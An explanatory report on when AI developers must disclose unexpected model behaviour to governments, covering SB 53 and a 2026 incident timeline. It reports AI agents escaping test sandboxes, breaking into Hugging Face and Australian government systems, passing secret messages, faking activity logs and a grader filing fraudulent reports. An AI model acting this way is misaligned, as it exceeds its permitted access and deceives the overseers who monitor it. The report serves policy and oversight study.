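# When AI developers must tell government about unexpected AI behaviour

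## What it means to owe disclosure to an overseer

Companies that train advanced AI models are often the first to learn that a model has done something nobody intended. Reporting law determines whether they must tell the government, and how soon. The developer, the company that trains and controls a model, owes this duty to the overseer, a public body with legal authority to receive reports about an AI system or to act on them. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that take very large amounts of computation to train.

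A case from autumn 2026 shows the decision a developer faces. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, and the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website. It filed twenty incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and nineteen in August, and the company noticed only in late September. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then told the government itself. Its possible audiences were the department whose website had received the forms, whatever body oversees AI, its future shareholders (it filed for a public share offering in late October) and the public. No single rule in American law covered all of them.

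An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, so the visa applications count as one even though they hurt nobody. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Unexpected behaviour is anything a system does that its developer neither intended nor predicted. It is called emergent when it appears with scale or training without anyone having designed it in. Unexpected behaviour can be harmless, as when a model solves a problem in a way its makers had not thought of. Incidents are not always unexpected, since a known flaw can injure someone.

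Other sources define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats a near miss as one kind of incident. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many policy standards, counts only events that led to actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, also accepts "near harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds that the choice among them affects what companies monitor and report.

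### Why governments want a duty

When a model misbehaves in testing, the company holds the logs, the instructions the model was working from and the model itself. The State Department had twenty incomplete forms, but Anthropic had the record that explained them. Outsiders still bear part of the risk, and the company can benefit from staying silent, because a candid report may show what failed and what the engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer points out, that information is useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as well as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

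*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, supports this argument from unequal information with the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American regulation, in 1966, put a single cautious line on the packet, which the companies had lobbied for in place of stronger warnings. Smokers lost years in which they might have quit, and the companies later paid heavily in litigation.

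The California Report on Frontier AI Policy explicitly does not ascribe the tobacco companies' motives to AI developers. Like those companies, though, developers are sellers who know more about a risk than the regulator does and profit from the gap. AI is the harder case in one respect, because outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless the company gives them access, whereas outside doctors could study smokers and had done so by the 1950s.

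One proposed remedy is adverse event reporting, a practice familiar from medicine, in which companies and users report specified events to a government body. The body can then learn of dangers it had not thought to look for and spot weaknesses that several developers share but each has seen only once. Without such reports, officials depend on the press. A British report covered by ITPro made this complaint and urged the technology ministry to learn of novel harms through a proven reporting process rather than from the news.

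Evidence that reporting duties work comes mostly from other fields. Wei and Heim cite an analysis by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Complaints are an indirect measure, and data breaches differ from unexpected AI behaviour, but the result suggests that a duty to report can change how firms behave before anything goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues note that administering mandatory cyber-incident reports in the United States may cost billions of dollars over ten years, and that compliance can be low even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They still think the benefits of cyber reporting probably far exceed the cost, though this assumes that the agency has enough staff to read the reports.

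### Four audiences

A developer may owe information to the overseer, to the people or firms affected, to investors and to the public. A duty to one is not a duty to the others, and the visa case shows how easily they blur. The State Department belongs to the government, but here it was an affected party, in the same position as any owner of a website that a model had used without permission. Telling it was a notice to the affected, and would not by itself have discharged a duty to report to an overseer. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), reserve the term "incident reporting" for formal notice to a designated government body and separate it from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. (NIST is the US standards institute.)

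The test for what must be disclosed also differs by audience. An explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 describes the American rules. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, so an alarming test result with no bearing on the company's finances may never qualify. All fifty states require companies to notify individuals when a breach exposes certain personal data, but a model can act far outside its limits without exposing any. The public has no broad right to be told about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

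There are good reasons to tell these groups different things at different times. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to favour publication in many cases, because journalists, academics and ordinary users are often the first to identify a harm. But they want details of an unfixed vulnerability to go first to those who can fix it, and they think developers can safely share commercial secrets with a government that protects them well.

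Federal guidance from October 2026 similarly separates the audiences for disclosure. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to meet their legal reporting duties, voluntarily share further information with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public early where appropriate. A Russian-language summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), also lists notifying everyone affected.

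Outside parties affected by an agent's behaviour are easy to neglect. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of a security company, examines roughly thirty accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half involved an outside party, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered. He objects that the guidance is written mainly for developers. His firm has a commercial interest in worried customers, but his count is evidence against treating testing as a company's private affair.

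### The six parts of a reporting duty

The trigger is the legal definition of which events a developer must report. In the EU's AI Act, for instance, one trigger is a death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to.

The clock is the time a developer has to report, counted from a defined moment. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill in the US Congress that would give developers seven days from discovery. The starting point can matter more than the number of days. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and the company took 72 days to notice. A seven-day clock would have run out in July if it started with the event, but would not have begun until late September if it started with discovery.

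A disclosure duty specifies what a report must contain and who receives it. Under American rules, publicly traded companies must report the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a cybersecurity incident. Because an AI developer seldom understands an event in its first days, Wei and Heim suggest a short early notice for severe incidents, which the company can amend as it investigates. Under California's frontier AI law, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

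Confidentiality rules determine who else may read the developer's report. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies keep reports confidential to protect proprietary information but have the power to share anonymised findings with other developers. The sanction is the penalty for failing to comply, such as the fine of up to $1 million per violation in California's law.

A government can announce a duty to disclose without specifying several of these parts. After the visa applications came to light, the White House's Super Intelligence Force (the administration says "super intelligence" where others say AI) declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and that this was not optional. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that the task force demanded disclosure from Anthropic to the affected entities and the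 public. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the account of the statement specified neither a way to monitor compliance nor a penalty. The task force did not assign an official to design a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials until some days later. A company that wanted to obey on the first day would have had to guess what counted as an incident and which office to call.

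### Writing a trigger for what nobody predicted

The trigger for disclosure is the hardest part of a rule on unexpected behaviour to draft, because it must describe in advance something nobody foresaw. A developer facing a fine needs to know when an event happens whether it counts. Bommasani and colleagues want criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen and emergent risks, yet narrow enough to keep trivial reports from crowding out useful ones. They would begin with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it as reports come in. But a narrow trigger yields little information about the events it leaves out, so the overseer needs some other source to learn where to widen it.

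Lawmakers most often define what must be reported by listing harms. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. This approach copes fairly well with unexpected behaviour, since a death counts whatever the model did to cause it. But the overseer hears only after the harm has happened. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow a similar pattern, but if they do even roughly, a rule triggered by harm misses most of the incidents that could serve as warnings. Such a rule would also have missed the visa applications.

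Listing reportable behaviours allows an earlier warning. The congressional bill would require reports when a model tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. California's law covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. However, a list covers only the behaviours its drafters foresaw. A model that files real visa forms because the practice copy is broken is not obviously evading oversight or deceiving anyone. Companies may also read a list narrowly. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies then left breaches unreported even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. Where states closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

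The remaining approach is to require a report of any deviation from what the developer expected or allowed. The October guidance comes close, though it is voluntary. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Actions an attacker induced do not count as the primary cause. The visa applications fit this definition well.

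This definition would have its own problems if it became law. Agents often depart from instructions in small ways; Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions one that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The word "significant" would exclude such cases, but the company would decide what counts as significant. The company would also set the baseline, so a developer that sets loose limits, or never writes down what it expects a model to do, would have few deviations to report. The definition would also not cover a model that turns out to have a dangerous new ability but hasn't broken any limit.

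Drafters can combine the approaches. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the proposed act would let the US government order an emergency shutdown after unintended AI conduct causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, when a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, or when it pursues a goal its developer never intended. For reporting, which the act does not address, a common proposal is to divide events by severity. One expert quoted by Bloomberg Government would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons materials, and make reports of near misses voluntary.

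*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no instrument with a binding duty to report a near miss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves the decision largely to the developer, whereas Korean guidance for the financial sector treats concern that an incident may occur as enough reason to tell the supervisor. Under the split that Bloomberg Government describes, Anthropic's report to an overseer about the visa forms would have been voluntary.

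## Who was told, and when, in the AI incidents of 2026

AI developers had wide discretion in 2026 over whom they told about an incident and how soon. OpenAI alerted one Australian state government within 48 hours after an agent entered a system without permission. The company took almost three months to alert the federal agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

A three-month gap between an incident and its disclosure can mean that the company did not know what its model had done, or that it knew and had not yet told anyone. In most cases with known dates, more time passed before the company discovered the incident than between discovery and disclosure.

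### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet, but they reached it on 8 July and searched for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, because they inferred that the answers might be there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

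Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had informed the authorities and the public before the developer knew that it was involved.

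OpenAI contacted Hugging Face at about the same time, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July. The timeline that OpenAI presented at the Black Hat security conference, given in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, though nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face access credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its agents were probably responsible, and it told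 the public on 21 July.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face within a day of connecting its own agents to the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, counts from the intrusion itself on 11 July. Both figures are fair, but for nearly all of the ten days OpenAI had not worked out what its agents had done.

OpenAI had some chances to work this out sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to them on the day the technical report came out, and the dates here come from that report. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the same cyber evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken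 administrator-level control of an internal software service, and it shut the service down that day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The event of 5 July was at least a near miss. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses to an overseer immediately, the overseer could have heard about it six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. That assumes someone at OpenAI would have recognised the event as a near miss. The company says the leaders in charge of incident response did not at the time grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

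OpenAI did promptly tell one outside party about the flaw its agents had used. On 6 July it informed JFrog, which makes the software they had compromised. By long-standing custom, security teams tell software makers about flaws in their products, and OpenAI did so within a day. It had no comparable custom for reporting that its own agents had found and exploited the flaw.

OpenAI took 36 days after its announcement to publish a technical report explaining what had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on the company three days after the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on. A spokesperson promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, but gave no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, and two research organisations,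 METR and Redwood Research, published their own inquiry into the agents' behaviour.

Hugging Face published what it knew and corrected it later. In its first notice, the company described access to limited internal datasets and said it was still assessing the effects on customers. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a fuller technical account followed on 27 July. Later edits changed the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July the company corrected its account of the part third parties played. These corrections were presumably embarrassing, but customers knew within days that something had happened. Wei and Heim suggest a short early notice that the company amends as it learns more, which would produce much the same sequence.

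### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is less favourable to OpenAI. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The break-in happened in the early hours of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts give both dates.

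The agent copied non-public health statistics and some internal files. The data were aggregates, and the government believes no personal information was involved, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Investigators nonetheless described the incident as the first autonomous hack of a government website.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the event for almost eight weeks. The company found it while reviewing its training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, whereas Infobae says it was discovered on 11 August. Time zones may explain the difference.

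OpenAI then waited another 29 days. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, its security team emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". The team wrote that an OpenAI model had found the vulnerability and used it to read files, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. It also offered a briefing. The team sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which the agency's staff check once a day. They opened it on the afternoon of 11 September, nearly 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

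The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. These details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. In some of them, government staff worry that OpenAI will announce the breach before they are ready to. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public in late September, about fourteen weeks after it happened.

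Australia was responsible for some of this delay. A designated office for AI reports, with somebody on duty, would have saved most of the nine days. OpenAI could also have tried harder to reach a person, since it was reporting that its own agent had entered a government system, and the tip line was meant for members of the public who spot a weakness. OpenAI told Services Australia, the affected agency, but not the bodies in Canberra that deal with AI and national cybersecurity, so they had to wait for the agency to pass the message on.

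### OpenAI's apology and its evidence

OpenAI had apologised publicly by 29 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported, and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry on AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Kwon opened the hearing in Sydney on 6 October by apologising again. In the statement quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not directed to". He added that the company should have handled its response better.

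The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes Kwon as saying that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", which implies that the company had waited until it knew more. Checking whether the agent had touched patient records may well have taken part of the 29 days. But OpenAI could have emailed the agency in mid-August to say that the check was under way, and the agency could then have started looking for the weakness a month earlier.

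Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. He said it now monitored models in real time during testing, with an alarm for unforeseen internet use. According to Kwon, this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. The state's premier, Chris Minns, had earlier said that an agent entered a research database at the state's crime statistics office. If Kwon's account is right, OpenAI could have avoided much of the delay in the Medicare case with tools it was able to install within months.

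More cases emerged as the review continued. In September the Medicare portal was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents had accessed, and by the time of the hearing OpenAI had given notice of a sixth. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company had informed over 100 organisations worldwide. Most of those notices never became news stories, so the public cases are probably a small share of those disclosed privately to affected parties.

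Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face breach and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. The government has since promised to require disclosure, and in November it repeated its view that OpenAI's had been inadequate.

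### The cases that followed

The Hugging Face incident prompted other companies to review their own tests, or at least to speak about them. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a harmful software package released by one of the models ran on 15 systems. By late August, Meta had also said that one or more of its models had hacked real-world systems in testing before release. As far as the press accounts show, neither company was responding to a public accusation, but staying silent had become riskier by then.

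OpenAI did not volunteer information about another case. Between May and July, its agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the posts, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their report on 4 September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The wording suggests that OpenAI knew about the posts before the report came out.

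OpenAI said nobody had settled what a company should disclose. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* quotes the company's statement that it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents. OpenAI also mentioned work with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines, but grants that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. A reporting trigger based on harm would also have missed this case, because nobody was hurt and no systems failed.

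The promised framework was soon in use. On 16 September OpenAI published reports of six incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, identified them as the first reports under the new framework. By 25 September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Within hours it paused training of its latest models.

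Anthropic's visa applications and its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police also came to light that autumn.

### Disclosures from October to December

OpenAI's disclosure page listed nineteen incidents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest incidents on the page all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model under test made an unauthorised payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

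In another entry, which the company marked as critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. The page did not name the government, and OpenAI did not immediately answer Fortune's question about it. The public can learn from an entry like this that something happened, but cannot use it to check whether the affected government knows.

The more recent entries appeared faster. On 6 October a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, and the incident was on the page within ten days. On 18 November the company disclosed an event from a few weeks earlier. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes how an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so this was a near miss at most. OpenAI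 offered a possible cause but said it was uncertain. In July the company had taken longer to publish an explanation, holding back the details until its review was complete.

The order was different for a discovery that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on 5 December. According to the statement, reproduced in Dnews' Greek report *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, unreleased models at the two companies had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that protect the internet. The companies say they told the US government immediately and consulted it on what to publish and when. The government had already mentioned the findings in an announcement on 2 December. The companies are still withholding their methods.

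The researchers were testing for this ability, so no model had misbehaved and the event would not count as an incident. It does show that developers can reach the right officials quickly when they judge a finding important enough. The public learned of it later, much as Bommasani and colleagues advise for unfixed vulnerabilities.

### The dates side by side

The table lists the cases whose dates allow a comparison. Days are numbered from the start of each event, and a dash means the accounts above include no date.

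| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected party | Notice to government | Notice to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (day 9) | 20 July (day 9) | By 16 July (day 5), from Hugging Face | 16 July (day 5), from Hugging Face; 21 July (day 10), from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (day 54) | 10 September (day 83) | Prime Minister's office, about 19 September (day 92) | Late September (about day 100), from the Prime Minister |
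| DseWiki (OpenAI) | May to July | – | – | – | 4 September, from researchers; 5 September, from OpenAI (at least 5 weeks after the last posts) |
| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | September (day 67 or later) | – | – | Mid-October (about day 110) |
| Grading model (OpenAI) | 6 October | – | – | – | By 16 October (day 10) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | – | 30 July (day 91 or later) |
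| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September (about 4 months after the first form) | Autumn | The affected party was a government department | Autumn |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September (day 72) | – | – | Autumn |

Outsiders were the first to publicise the two cases that did most to change OpenAI's conduct. Hugging Face announced the July breach without knowing who was behind it, and independent researchers exposed the wiki posts. OpenAI had its new framework ready less than two weeks after the researchers' report. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the agency before anyone else had found out, but the Prime Minister told the public. The developers were the first to disclose the cases of Anthropic's three organisations, the visa forms and most of the entries on OpenAI's page. But many of these disclosures came from reviews that OpenAI and Anthropic began only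 after the Hugging Face breach.

Much of the delay cannot be called concealment, because a company can conceal only what it knows. OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face on 13 July what it did not find out until 20 July. The unfinished investigation is also a reasonable explanation for the five weeks before the technical report, since the victim already had the essential facts. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it lasts for months, because a company decides how closely to watch its own tests. The hardest period to defend is from 12 August to 10 September, when OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record and the agency that ran the portal did not know about it.

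These cases seem fairly typical of the wider record, so far as anyone has measured it. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. As of 30 October, it listed 59 incidents that occurred between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that this "might as well be two years", though he accepted that the right interval depends on the type of incident and how long a company needs to fix the weakness.

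The ledger is a vendor's count and covers only publicly reported incidents. It leaves out any incident that a company has kept quiet for a year, so the typical delay across all incidents is probably longer than 70 days. The 70-day figure also combines the time before discovery with the time after it, so it doesn't show how long companies stayed silent once they knew.

Manifold's figures on content are less affected by this problem, since they describe what companies included in their disclosures. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. Companies that omit the root cause are not always withholding it. OpenAI's November report on the email scripts would presumably fall short on this measure too, because the company did not yet know why the agent had written them.

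## What American law requires

American law appears to have required few, if any, of the disclosures AI developers made in 2026. Congress has never passed a law requiring developers to report dangerous model behaviour. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, but they require reports only in narrow circumstances. California officials thought their state's law did not cover AI agents that broke out of a test and into another company's servers.

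### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers must report every critical safety incident, a term that covers four kinds of event:

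- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

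A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

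These definitions omit much that a government might want to know about. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it unless somebody was hurt. Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. However, the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. For example, a developer might find that its agent has entered a hospital's systems and could switch off equipment. If nobody has been hurt yet and the agent has not deceived the developer, SB 53 requires no report.

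It is also unclear when a developer counts as "discovering" an event. The reporting period might start when the developer learns what the model did, or only when the developer concludes that the event meets the definition. The second reading would give developers a reason to delay that conclusion.

The report includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later. Cal OES, the emergency office, has a page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

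The office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries could alert the state to unexpected behaviour well before anyone is hurt, because developers run their newest models internally first.

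*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) points out that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. SB 53 reduces this problem somewhat by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess internal risks, though each developer writes its own.

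Arnold and Llerena also find it confusing that some state laws restrict what a state may do with these assessments. SB 53 seems to be one of them. It requires the emergency office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Its list of documents that the office may share with other governments also omits the internal-use summaries, which are probably the documents federal security officials would most want to read.

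### Who can be fined

Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. The reporting section begins "a frontier developer shall report", while the penalty section covers only "a large frontier developer". *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for lawmakers shortly before the final votes, supports this reading by describing incident reporting as a duty of "any frontier model developer".

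A laboratory with plenty of investors but little revenue could train a model above the computing threshold, be required to send the state a report, and face no fine under SB 53 for withholding it. For a large developer, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

### The Hugging Face breach under the deception clause

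The breach of July 2026 injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could have made it reportable. That clause applies only if all of its several elements are present.

One kind of reportable incident under California's AI law is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", such as a test in which researchers give a model both a reason and an opportunity to lie to them. Two news reports describe the exclusion more broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

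Arnold and Llerena observe that nobody appears to have designed OpenAI's hacking test to produce an unexpected attack on a real company, let alone deception of OpenAI. The exclusion therefore does not apply, and the breach satisfies this element.

The next question is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena could not answer this in July because public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task.

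The evidence changed in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their inquiry. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers rely on such logs to see what their agents have done, so faking them looks very much like deception that subverts monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped through a software flaw, which involves no deception. But the clause covers monitoring as well as controls, so the faked logs could satisfy it even if the escape did not.

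The hardest element to satisfy is the last, that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach qualifies. More capable agents can do more damage, but the same is true of most improvements in AI. An incident with no injuries and limited financial harm is also far less severe than the disasters described in the statute.

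There is also a reasonable argument that the law required a report. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. Only the scale was missing, and the clause concerns risk, not damage already done. But the wording ties the risk to the deception, so the faked logs would have to show that a catastrophe had become materially more likely, and the statute does not specify a baseline for comparison. The case for a mandatory report was much stronger at the end of August than in July, but it still depended on an element that OpenAI could reasonably dispute.

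California's officials had reached their view before this evidence came out. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident may still have been reportable, because the deception clause depends on what a model did to its developer. The quoted remark does not mention the faked logs.

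Neither statement has the force of a court ruling. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who could seek a penalty, has announced an investigation into the hack. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, even though the state did not think the company had to file a report.

Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the agents' takeover of the German wiki. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

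### A trigger that requires the answers first

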